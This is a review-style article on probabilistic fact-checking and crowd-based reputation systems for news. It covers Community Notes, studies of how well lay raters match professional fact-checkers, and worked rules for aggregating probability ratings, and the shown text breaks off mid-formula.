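# Probabilistic Fact-Checking and Decentralised Reputation Systems for News: Designs and Empirical Tests

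## The problem and the parts of a rating system

Probabilistic fact-checking states how likely a news claim is to be true instead of ruling it true or false. Decentralised reputation systems spread the judging over many people (lay users, experts and, lately, AI models) and give some of them more influence based on their past judgments. Designers often combine the two. Many raters score a claim, or a short correction attached to it, and a public rule turns their scores into a number or label beside the story. Community Notes on X, the best-known system in operation, publishes written corrections but no probabilities. Many of the other designs exist only as experiments or proposals.

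Interest in such systems comes mostly from the limits of the older method, in which trained journalists investigate claims one at a time.

### What professional fact-checkers leave unchecked

Fact-checking is a small profession. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide at the start of June 2026. Ten had opened during 2025 and more than thirty had stopped. Most have few staff. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey behind the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff in 2025, the year Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Fact-checkers therefore have to choose which claims to check. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, says in a passage that Ballotpedia quotes that "we can't feasibly check all claims",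 and its journalists pick the most newsworthy.

Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched Google for fact-checks of 135 rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections that researchers had logged on X as false, misleading or unsupported. They found fact-checks for 63 of them (47%). The median first check came four days after the rumour appeared, by which time 79% of the posts about it were already up. Whether a rumour was checked depended much more on its type than on its popularity. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting, which often rest on a first-person account that is hard to disprove. Conditions for fact-checking were favourable, since this was a national election in the country with the most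 fact-checkers.

Coppola (2020), in *Fact-Checking at Scale with DimensionRank*, argues that hiring more staff will not close the gap. An article that checks one claim rests on some number N of further assumptions. Checking those takes N more articles, and checking their assumptions takes N² more, while the staff stays roughly constant. This overstates the workload, since in practice checkers stop at a source that most readers accept, and many articles rely on the same sources. A crowd of raters would also face the same regress. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because the supply of claims grows with the number of people posting and a newsroom's staff does not.

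Selection also skews the verdicts. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that fact-checkers do not publish the result of every investigation, and that the results they publish lean towards claims that turned out false. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". They also studied posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to check. Where Grok gave a clear answer, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. People who doubt a true story therefore seldom find a professional fact-check that confirms it.

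With partial coverage, readers who see warnings on some false stories may also assume that a story without one has passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. David Rand, one of the researchers who identified it in experiments, told MIT News that readers may think unlabelled content "might have been checked and verified". A little extra trust is reasonable. If 20 of 100 stories are false and checkers label ten of those, ten of the remaining 90 are false, so the risk that an unlabelled story is false drops from 20% to 11%. But readers will give the ten unlabelled false stories the same extra trust as the 80 true ones, and readers who think checkers catch nearly everything will trust both far more than they should.

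### One claim through the pipeline

Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Community Notes*, compared the note systems of X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube and found the same sequence in all four. A user posts, contributors write notes about the post, raters assess the notes, and the platform displays those judged helpful. Systems that rate claims directly skip the note but otherwise work in much the same way.

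In an invented example, someone posts, "Water bills in Millbrook have doubled since 2022." The utility's published tariffs show that the average monthly bill rose 80%, from $40 to $72.

First the post has to reach some raters. On all four platforms contributors can write notes on whatever they come across, so those who follow only one political side will mostly find that side's errors. Some platforms also offer contributors a feed of posts that need attention. Another option is to rate whole news sources, which Celadin, Capraro and colleagues tested because checks of single headlines cannot keep pace with posting. If the Millbrook post linked to a local paper, the paper's score would appear beside the post before anyone had checked a tariff.

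Say that five people rate the post, and that each gives a probability that bills have at least doubled. Three go by memory of their own bills and answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two look up the tariffs and answer 0.05 each. (X asks its raters something else: whether a note is helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.)

The next part is aggregation, the rule that combines many ratings into one result. The plain average here is 0.5, the same as if nobody knew anything, although two of the five raters know the answer. Weighting is meant to fix this. If the two who looked up the tariffs have a good record on earlier claims, a reputation rule might count each of their ratings three times, which lowers the average to 0.30.

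A publication rule then determines whether readers see anything. Suppose the system prints "probably false" below 0.2, "probably true" above 0.8, and nothing in between. At 0.30 the post gets no label, and the implied truth effect can make it seem more credible. If the two careful raters had each counted eight times, the result would have been 0.17 and the system would have labelled the post "probably false". A bridging system, which publishes something only if raters who usually disagree with each other approve it, would instead look for support from both sides of any dispute in Millbrook about its utility. Community Notes does this, and X also applies a filter that doesn't depend on ratings. Wack and Warren found in the scoring code that a note saying a post is *not* misleading can never appear under it. Contributors had still written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study's sample.

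The last part is display. A label can sit under the post, cover it until the reader dismisses the label, or appear only after a click. The platform can also notify people who have already shared the post. It could show the post to fewer people, though all four platforms that Lloyd and colleagues studied say they do not do this to posts with notes.

Earlier systems arranged these steps differently, and most have closed. WikiTrust, which a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built for Wikipedia in the late 2000s, computed an author's reputation from how long the author's words survived later editing, without asking anyone for ratings. It shaded doubtful passages orange. Critics objected that this measured agreement among editors rather than truth, and that people who worked on contested articles would look unreliable because others kept reverting them. By 2012 it appeared to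 be inactive. Our.News, which launched in 2017, gave articles a "nutrition label" that combined facts about the publisher, outside fact-checks, automatic classification and reader ratings. It has been inactive since July 2023. Of these systems, only Twitter's Birdwatch has lasted. It opened in January 2021 on a separate site and at first chose notes by majority vote. By December 2022 it had been renamed Community Notes, and since that month users worldwide have seen its notes under posts.

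### Three meanings of "decentralised"

None of these systems has an editor who decides each case, so their advocates tend to call them decentralised. The word can mean that many people do the judging. It can also mean that an open algorithm weights their judgements, so outsiders can read the rule and recompute the result. Or it can mean that no central operator runs the system, so no company can change the rule or switch it off. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

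Community Notes has many judges, and its scoring code and ratings are public, which let Wack and Warren find the filter on confirming notes. But X runs the system, admits the contributors and can change the scoring rule. In March 2022, for example, it stopped assigning a status to confirming notes for some months. Meta, TikTok and YouTube say their systems build on X's algorithm, yet Lloyd and colleagues found that none of the three publishes its code or data. YouTube lets users write notes but pays third parties to rate them.

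In a reader-chosen trust network, each reader names the people or organisations whose judgment they trust, and the software weights ratings to match. It may also give some weight to the people those sources trust. Two neighbours may therefore see different scores for the Millbrook post. Readers control the weighting, though one company may still own the server. A reader who trusts only like-minded people will see scores that reflect the opinions they already hold.

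Blockchain systems keep ratings and payments on a ledger that many independent computers maintain, and run the aggregation rule as code on that ledger. They come closest to having no central operator. But if a system weights votes by the number of tokens each person holds, a few rich holders can outvote everybody else. The ledger also doesn't contain the water tariffs, so somebody still has to look them up and report them honestly. Both kinds of design remain largely untested on news.

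### Verdicts, scales and probabilities

The Millbrook raters gave probabilities, but most fact-checking does not produce them. Coppola distinguishes two kinds of fact-checking. Boolean fact-checking labels a statement "true" or "false", and Coppola treats a probability between 0 and 1 as a variant of it. Relational fact-checking finds other documents or statements and marks whether each supports or contradicts the original. Coppola considers the relational kind more basic because people can do it without first settling what is true, and suggests that software could later work out true-or-false labels from these links. In his design, users mark each comment as agreeing or disagreeing with a statement and score its importance, and a reader can then ask for the best arguments on either side. Community Notes is closer to relational than to Boolean fact-checking, because readers of the Millbrook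 post would get a sentence about the tariffs and a link, and would draw the conclusion themselves.

An ordered scale falls between a bare verdict and a probability. PolitiFact uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Coppola reads Pants on Fire as a way of indicating low probability, but this confuses a statement's accuracy with the checker's confidence. PolitiFact defines Half True as partially accurate but missing important details or context, which describes the statement and not how sure the checker is. Someone with the Millbrook tariffs could be certain that the post is Half True, and would put the probability that bills at least doubled at almost zero. The distances between ratings are also undefined, so averaging them requires guessing how many ratings of Mostly False should offset one of True. PolitiFact's founder, writing in the Duke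 Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), concedes that reducing a complex check to a rating like Half True is subjective, though he thinks it a great service to readers who will not get through a thousand words.

A probability also expresses uncertainty. Platforms and readers can then set their own thresholds, software can combine estimates from different people, and anyone can check a long run of estimates against what turned out to be true. But the claim must be precise enough to check, as "Bills have at least doubled" is. Coppola's own example, that the American economy is strong in 2020, can't be checked, at least until somebody defines "strong", so giving it a probability of 0.7 would mean little.

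### Testing the numbers

Probabilities are convenient to combine as log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, and 0.8 has about 1.39. The log odds from independent pieces of evidence add up. If each of two pieces would alone move an undecided reader to 0.8, together they give log odds of 2.77, or a probability of 0.94. Two raters who have read the same article are not fully independent, so they supply something closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

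Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency. Of 100 claims that a well-calibrated system rates at 0.8, about 80 are true. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. A system that gave 0.51 to every post on which Grok returned a clear verdict in Wack and Warren's sample would be almost perfectly calibrated against those verdicts, but useless because it would rate true and false posts the same.

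Researchers also report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it unchanged but make the scores badly calibrated.

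Neither measure shows how useful a warning will be in practice, because that depends on the base rate, the share of true or false items in the set. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 214,646 archived fact-checks, in which 76.3% of claims were false, 4.3% true and the rest unclear, so a program that always answered "false" would be right on 95% of the clear cases. Misinformation makes up a much smaller share of social media posts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) had fact-checkers label posts from four European countries and estimated the share at 20.1% on TikTok, 8.7% on X and 1.3% on LinkedIn. They found most of the posts by searching for keywords on contested subjects such as migration and the war in Ukraine, so the share in whole feeds is probably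 lower. Allowing for the choice of keywords and for labelling errors widens the TikTok estimate to 15–27%.

These differences greatly affect the share of flags that are correct. Raters who flag 80% of false posts and wrongly flag 10% of the others would make about 161 correct flags and 80 wrong ones among 1,000 posts at TikTok's rate. At LinkedIn's rate, the same raters would make about 10 correct flags and 99 wrong ones.

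All of these tests need a ground truth, a set of answers that researchers can mark a system against. For news, this is usually the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault and colleagues in which three hired fact-checkers rated the same 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An older version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9%, which is about what another professional would have scored.

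## How well ordinary people judge the truth of news

A crowd can be accurate even if its members are not, provided that their errors cancel out. In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) recall the standard example, in which visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was a pound off, although nobody guessed the weight exactly. They point out that news is a harder test because nobody was trying to mislead the visitors about the ox, whereas people who invent stories want readers to believe them. A well-made false story pushes most raters' errors in the same direction, and adding raters does not remove a shared error. In 2021 two research groups tested crowds on real articles and came to different conclusions.

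### Articles from Facebook's queue

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues wanted articles of the kind that a platform sends to fact-checkers. Facebook gave them 796 links, chosen with software that favoured articles that dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then picked 207 of the remaining 463 at random.

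Three experienced freelance fact-checkers read every article and researched its central claim online. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each rated 20 articles. Half saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web address. The lay raters took 36 seconds per article on average. Both groups rated articles on seven scales, such as how accurate, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven answers into one score. Both groups also classified each article as true, misleading or false, or said they weren't sure.

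The three fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was r = 0.62, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of articles, only two agreed for 42.0%, and each chose a different category for 8.7%.

The researchers formed crowds by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random from the people who had rated an article, and repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size. When raters saw the publisher, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' correlation with each other, 0.62. When raters did not see the publisher, it took twelve to match the fact-checkers. With 22 raters who saw the publisher, the correlation reached 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

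The team also tested whether the crowd's scores separated articles that the fact-checkers had mostly called true from the rest. A crowd of 26 that saw the publisher reached an AUC of 0.86, and larger crowds added little. The AUC was 0.90 to 0.92 on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 0.74 to 0.78 on the other 105. Ten ratings cost the team about $0.90 per article.

Comparing 0.66 with 0.62 makes the crowd look better than it is. The 0.62 comes from comparing fact-checkers in pairs, but the researchers compared the crowd with the average of all three, which is steadier than any one person's score. If the three fact-checkers' scores vary about equally, a fourth like them would correlate with that average at 0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.72. By that standard, a crowd of 22 comes fairly close to one fact-checker and a crowd of eight is clearly behind. The crowd's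 score is still impressive for people who had read a headline and one more sentence.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of Community Notes, cites Allen and colleagues for the claim that a small balanced crowd can match professionals on contested political news. However, the lay raters did no better on politics than on other subjects. They agreed with the fact-checkers about equally on both, but the fact-checkers agreed less with each other on politics (0.56, against 0.69 elsewhere).

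### New stories from unreliable sites

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds on stories that nobody had checked yet. Each day the researchers took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication, which produced 12,883 ratings of 135 articles. The study treated the panel's most common verdict as the right answer. The panel had six members, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, where the researchers work.

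As a benchmark, the researchers measured how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others, which was 72.8% of the time. They then formed crowds of one to 25 lay raters. With simple rules, such as taking the crowd's most common answer, random and politically balanced crowds both stayed below 63%, while crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

The researchers also trained machine-learning models to predict the fact-checkers' verdict from the crowd's answers. Most of these models did no better than the simple rules. Two of them reached 68%, one using 25 ordinary raters and the other ten with high political knowledge. The professional benchmark for the articles in that test was 69.4%.

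Godel and colleagues conclude that neither approach performs at the level of professional fact-checkers. This is well supported for the simple rules, which fall ten points short, but much less certain for the two best models. Their gap of 1.4 points amounts to about two of the 135 articles, and a percentage measured on so small a sample has a standard error of about four points. However, these two models were the best of many, so their scores probably make them look slightly better than they are.

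### Why the results differ

Sanderson and Tucker, who both worked on the study of new stories, say the designs differed in which articles the raters saw, how old the articles were, and whether raters saw the full text.

The choice of articles probably matters most. Godel's articles all came from sites with a record of publishing false stories, while Allen's came from a wide range of publishers. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, rated the publishers of 59 of Allen's 207 articles "mostly factual" or higher and placed only 23 in its lowest groups. When publishers vary this much, raters can do fairly well by trusting the familiar ones. When every article comes from a dubious site, they have to tell the site's true stories from its false ones. Sanderson and Tucker report preliminary work in which people judged mainstream articles significantly better than articles from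 low-quality sites. Allen's team also found that crowds did much better on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier experiment than on Facebook's.

The age of the articles explains less than it seems to. Many of Allen's articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established, but lay raters do not seem to get better at spotting a false story as it ages. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed the same articles to one group of Americans within two days of publication and to another three to six months later. Their reported effects imply that about 32% of the first group and 37% of the second rated the false or misleading articles true before looking anything up. Age may have helped Allen's fact-checkers, who had more published evidence to find.

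Godel's crowds did worse than Allen's even though only Godel's raters received the full article, which is easier to judge. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) gave some people the whole article and others only the headline and opening sentence. The full text raised the chance of a correct judgment by 5.9 percentage points when the publisher was visible and by 8.9 when it wasn't.

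The researchers also measured different things. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, attribute the disagreement partly to the lenient benchmark in Allen's study. An AUC of 0.86 also cannot be compared with 63% correct, because AUC measures only how well the crowd ranked the articles. When Allen's team set a cut-off and counted correct answers, the crowd was right on 74.2% of articles that divided the fact-checkers and 82.6% of those on which they were unanimous. Those figures are higher than Godel's, but they come from a simpler choice between "true" and everything else.

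Godel's design better matches a system that labels breaking stories, because it tested the crowd in the days when a label can still reach most readers, before any published fact-check could help. Allen's better matches a platform working through a queue of flagged articles, or readers who see only headlines in a feed. However, Allen's design depends on articles selected by Facebook, and the researchers could not audit that selection. They concede that Facebook may have supplied easy articles to make crowdsourcing look good.

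### How often fact-checkers agree

Both studies rely on fact-checkers' verdicts, and the three fact-checkers in Allen's study did not disagree unusually much. Four journalists also rated the same 207 articles. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.67, and their average correlated at 0.81 with the average of the original three. Allen and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings by two American organisations, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, that found a correlation of 0.66.

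Other comparisons make fact-checkers look almost unanimous. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, and found 749 claims that both had checked. The two sites' ratings differed on 228 of these claims (30%), according to the appendix, but only one pair of verdicts conflicted after the researchers adjusted for minor differences between the ratings.

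The same thing happens in an older study by Lim, who compared 1,178 PolitiFact checks of statements by the 2016 presidential candidates with 325 by the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only 77 statements appeared in both, according to an archived version of Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*. The two organisations gave 49 of them the same rating and 22 a similar one, so they agreed on 92% if similar ratings count as agreement and 64% if only identical ones do. Allen and colleagues cite Lim's study for an agreement score of just 0.47.

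So whether fact-checkers appear to agree depends on how finely the rating scale is divided and on which claims are compared. Fact-checking organisations prefer claims that they can settle. Claims that two organisations both chose are likely to be clearer still, and these made up only 6.4% of the total in the Snopes and PolitiFact data. Allen's fact-checkers had to rate whatever Facebook's software had flagged, including articles with a vague central claim or a true story under a slanted headline. A crowd system that rates whatever people post will encounter more such cases.

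### Scoring against a noisy yardstick

When experts disagree on half the articles, a system's score against their labels reflects their errors as well as its own. Suppose the experts label every claim true or false and are wrong about 10% of them. A perfect system would score 90%. A system that was right 90% of the time would score 82% if its errors were independent of theirs (0.9 × 0.9 for claims both get right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for claims both get wrong).

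The yardstick also distorts measured calibration. Of the claims that a perfectly calibrated system rates at 0.95, only 86% would count as true by this yardstick, so the system would look overconfident. Correcting this apparent overconfidence would make its calibration worse.

Correlations have a ceiling for the same reason. If individual fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a rater whose scores exactly matched the average of a very large panel of fact-checkers like Allen's would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.79 (the square root of 0.62). The same rater would correlate with the average of three at about 0.91. The crowd's correlation of 0.66 is therefore better compared with 0.91 than with 1.

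Shared errors distort the score in the other direction, because a crowd that believes the same mistaken news report as the fact-checkers gets credit for agreeing with them. The crowd's score could also depend on which profession supplies the answers. *Two Fault Lines* cites work by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowd ratings of credibility followed those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts.

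Researchers can reduce the effect of disagreement among fact-checkers by using several per claim and setting one aside as a benchmark, as Godel's group did, or by reporting unanimous and divided cases separately, as Allen's group did. Testing only on unanimous cases doesn't help, because nobody can tell beforehand which claims will divide the experts, so a live system has to rate them all. A probabilistic system could instead predict the share of fact-checkers who would call a claim true, so that a claim two out of three call true counts as 0.67. This makes use of the disagreement, but the system would then be forecasting expert opinion rather than estimating the probability that the claim is true.

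### Which raters do better

Allen and colleagues compared raters on political knowledge, party and cognitive reflection, the habit of thinking a problem through instead of going with the first answer that comes to mind. Among both Democrats and Republicans, people who scored higher on political knowledge or reflection agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet a crowd of 26 drawn only from the higher-scoring half on either trait did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd, because in a crowd that large the weaker raters' scattered errors mostly cancel out. Selecting the higher-scoring half did roughly halve the number of raters needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement.

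Godel's results fit this pattern. Ten politically knowledgeable raters did as well as 25 ordinary ones under the best models, and under the simple rules knowledge added only about a point. Choosing good raters mostly reduces the number needed. It could matter more in systems that weight each rater individually, which neither group tested on articles in this way.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. They may have judged more accurately, or they may have shared the fact-checkers' outlook. The gap also appeared on non-political articles, where a shared political outlook should matter less, which is some evidence for accuracy. But the raters were not nationally representative, and Republicans on Mechanical Turk may differ from other Republicans. The question matters less to a designer, because a crowd of Democrats alone was not significantly closer to the fact-checkers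 than a balanced one. A balanced crowd is easier to defend and performed almost as well. The case for balance depends on the two camps being about the same size, as they are in the United States. Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true.

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano 2023, revised 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports a series of larger crowdsourcing experiments at the University of Udine. Individual lay raters agreed little with one another, but their combined judgments matched experts' well once the researchers merged neighbouring grades of truthfulness. Raters' backgrounds influenced their judgments, while the choice of rating scale did not affect quality. Soprano also repeated an experiment on COVID-19 statements over time and found that quality improved with experience. This matters for ongoing rating systems, because their regular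 raters get far more practice than someone who does one paid task.

### Whether looking things up helps

In the Millbrook example, the two raters who looked up the water tariffs were right and the three who relied on memory were wrong. Resnick and colleagues tested whether looking up evidence also helps people judge news. They had liberal and conservative raters judge 374 articles, including those from both earlier studies. One group only gave a judgment. A second group first had to search for evidence and link to the best they found. A third group did not search but looked at links the second group had collected.

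Both kinds of evidence reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives, and searching brought raters closest to journalists' verdicts. A panel of sixteen or more searchers predicted a held-out journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did. This comparison is stricter than Allen's because the crowd and the journalists had to predict the same ratings. Resnick told the University of Michigan School of Information that crowds can reasonably stand in for ground truth where a panel of journalists is too expensive, "but only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching".

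In five studies, Aslett and colleagues asked Americans to judge popular articles and told some of them to search online first. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points. In the second study, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed to false or misleading.

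The last study suggests that poor search results caused the increase in belief. With the participants' consent, a browser add-on recorded what Google had shown them. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, against 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief increased only among people with poor search results. When people pasted in the article's own headline or address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, but 63% of searches that included "engineered" did. The researchers call this a data void, meaning that few reliable outlets use the phrase, so the sites that repeat the story fill the results.

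Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, an effect that matters just as much for a rating system. In the two studies where separate groups judged articles with and without searching, belief in true articles rose by 7.2 and 15 points, slightly more than belief in false ones (5.7 and 10.7). In the three studies where people searched after giving a first answer, belief rose less for true articles than for false ones. Overall, searching made people more credulous and barely better at telling true from false.

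Some of the conflict between Aslett's and Resnick's results comes from what each group measured. Resnick's group scored panels on all articles, where a few raters who find good evidence can raise the average, while Aslett's group counted individuals who believed a false story. Resnick's raters also had to supply a link, which takes more care than following a suggestion to search, and reliable evidence was easier to find for the older articles in the set. Asking raters for evidence seems worthwhile if they must show it to others, but they should not search with the story's own wording, and there may be no good evidence yet for a story that is a day old.

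If raters search the web and find the published fact-check, the experiment measures their ability to use a search engine rather than their judgment of the news. Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, mention an earlier team that removed fact-checkers' verdicts from the search results for this reason.

### Raters who choose what to judge

All of these experiments assigned articles to raters, but on most platforms people choose what to judge, so their motives can affect which posts get rated. Martel (2024) notes that users of community fact-checking systems are more likely to flag posts from the other political side, and that some may report content because they oppose it rather than because it is inaccurate. In a review of the field, summarised by the Association for Psychological Science in *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, Martel and three co-authors argue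 that because both sides do this, the biases roughly cancel out in a politically balanced crowd. But people can organise against content they dislike, and they are more likely to rate posts that already have a lot of attention. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) adds that raters in Community Notes tend to avoid effort. Allen's raters had less opportunity to do so because they were paid to complete a fixed set of articles.

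Saeed and colleagues compared users of Birdwatch, the early form of Community Notes, with professional fact-checkers. They collected the notes users had written by September 2021 and matched 2,208 of the tweets those notes addressed to published fact-checks. In some settings the crowd's verdicts were comparable to the experts', but on some topics they were too inconsistent to act on. Users' ratings of source quality broadly agreed with those of a professional tool, but were markedly biased on some political topics.

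The crowds were also much smaller than in the experiments. The 11,871 tweets in the full dataset had 15,445 notes in total, and most tweets had only one or two. Most notes had fewer than five ratings. The most active contributor had written notes on 656 tweets, about 71% of them on American politics, and was the only contributor to write notes on 643 of the 656.

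## Combining many probability ratings into one

Most Birdwatch notes received few ratings. When a note or claim has so few, one confident or careless person can settle the outcome, and how easily depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose five people rate a claim at 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Most of the rules below use log odds, which are 2.20 for a rating of 0.9 and −0.85 for 0.3.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
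|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | three ratings above 0.5, two below | true, by 3 to 2 |
| Mean | 2.8 / 5 | 0.56 |
| Summed log odds | 2.20 + 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 − 0.85 = 1.76 | 0.85 |
| Averaged log odds | 1.76 / 5 = 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Effective number of raters (2.5 of the 5) | 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.88 | 0.71 |

A system converts a total s back into a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Under all five rules, the claim is more likely true than false, but a platform that labels claims above 0.8 would label this one under only one rule. Each rule is correct under a different assumption about what the raters know.

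### Votes and averages

A majority vote counts only whether each rating is above or below 0.5, so 0.51 counts as much as 0.99. It is the best rule if raters are equally accurate, right more often than wrong, and make their errors independently. Under those conditions, the majority's probability of being correct approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Five independent raters who are each right 62% of the time would produce a correct majority on 72% of claims, and 99 of them on about 99%.

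Real crowds stop improving long before that, because people share misconceptions, such as those from a hoax that everybody has seen. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a proof that, as the crowd grows, the share of wrong majorities approaches the share of cases in which these shared influences make the average rater more likely to be wrong than right. If 30 of every 100 claims mislead most people, a vote will get those 30 wrong whether a hundred people take part or a million. Shared influences that leave raters better than chance only slow the improvement.

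The mean takes raters' confidence into account. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) describe the mean as exactly right when each rater has sampled the same amount of evidence from a common pool. If five people have each seen ten reports about a claim, and each answers with the share that support it, the mean of their answers is the share of all fifty reports that support it.

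The mean of several ratings can never be more extreme than the most extreme rating. If five people each reach 0.7 from a different, unrelated piece of evidence, the mean is 0.7, although their combined evidence justifies 0.99.

### Adding or averaging log odds

Adding the log odds gives the right answer in that last case, when each rater has independent evidence and each rating is well calibrated. Statisticians call this rule the independent opinion pool. Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The five ratings correspond to odds of 9, 1.5, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.43, which multiply to 5.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.85.

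The simple sum also works only if true and false claims are equally common. Suppose that one in ten claims in a platform's queue is true, and that five raters who know nothing about a particular claim each answer 0.1. The sum then gives the claim a probability of about 1 in 59,000 of being true, although no rater has supplied any evidence. To avoid this, the system subtracts the log odds of the base rate from the log odds of each rating, adds up the differences, and adds the log odds of the base rate back once. The five uninformed ratings then combine to 0.1.

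Extreme ratings have great influence under this rule. A rating of 0.99 has log odds of 4.6, more than twice those of 0.9, and a rating of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds and would decide the claim by itself, so designers have to cap the scale. In the Millbrook example, where the two raters who looked up the tariffs answered 0.05, the sum gives 0.19, which is low enough for the "probably false" label even without reputation weights. But those two raters have more influence because their ratings are extreme, not because they did research. If the three who relied on memory had each answered 0.95, the result would have been 0.95.

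Averaging the log odds is right if all the raters have seen the same evidence and their ratings differ only because people are imprecise. With five raters, adding the log odds would count that evidence five times, and dividing by the number of raters corrects for this. The average and the sum always have the same sign, so the two rules give the same verdict and differ only in how far the combined probability is from 0.5.

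Most crowds are somewhere in between, since their members have read some of the same things. The usual way to measure the overlap is the effective number of independent raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The in-between rule multiplies the averaged log odds by n_eff. The result is the sum of the log odds when ρ is 0 (n_eff = n) and their average when ρ is 1 (n_eff = 1). At ρ = 0.25, five raters count as 2.5 independent ones, which gives the 0.71 in the table. The rule is exact when the raters' evidence has normally distributed noise with the same correlation between every pair, and an approximation otherwise.

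This rule divides the sum by n/n_eff, the number of actual raters per independent rater, which is 2 in the example. Stinson and colleagues describe it as dividing by the effective number, n_eff, but with five fully independent raters that would divide the sum by five, which is the right treatment when all five share the same evidence.

The effective number of independent raters cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between raters' errors. At ρ = 0.25, a hundred raters count as 3.9 independent ones, and a million count as just under four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap for nine AI models from seven developers, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared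 with about 0.02% for nine independent voters of the same accuracy. Kohli could calculate these figures because 100 people had labelled each item, and their labels were treated as the correct answers. A system without any known answers cannot measure ρ directly.

### Correcting each rater

These rules treat a rating of 0.9 as meaning the same thing from everybody. A system can check what a rater's 0.9 means if the rater has judged enough claims whose truth is now known. Suppose only 60% of the claims that the most confident of the five raters puts at 0.9 prove true. Replacing the 0.9 with 0.6 lowers the summed log odds from 1.76 to −0.04 and the probability from 0.85 to 0.49, so the verdict changes to false. The mean falls to exactly 0.5. The majority vote stays at three to two for true because 0.6 is still above 0.5.

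Few raters have enough past ratings for a separate correction at every point of the scale. Stinson and colleagues instead fit two numbers per person:

corrected log odds = (log odds of the rating) / c − b

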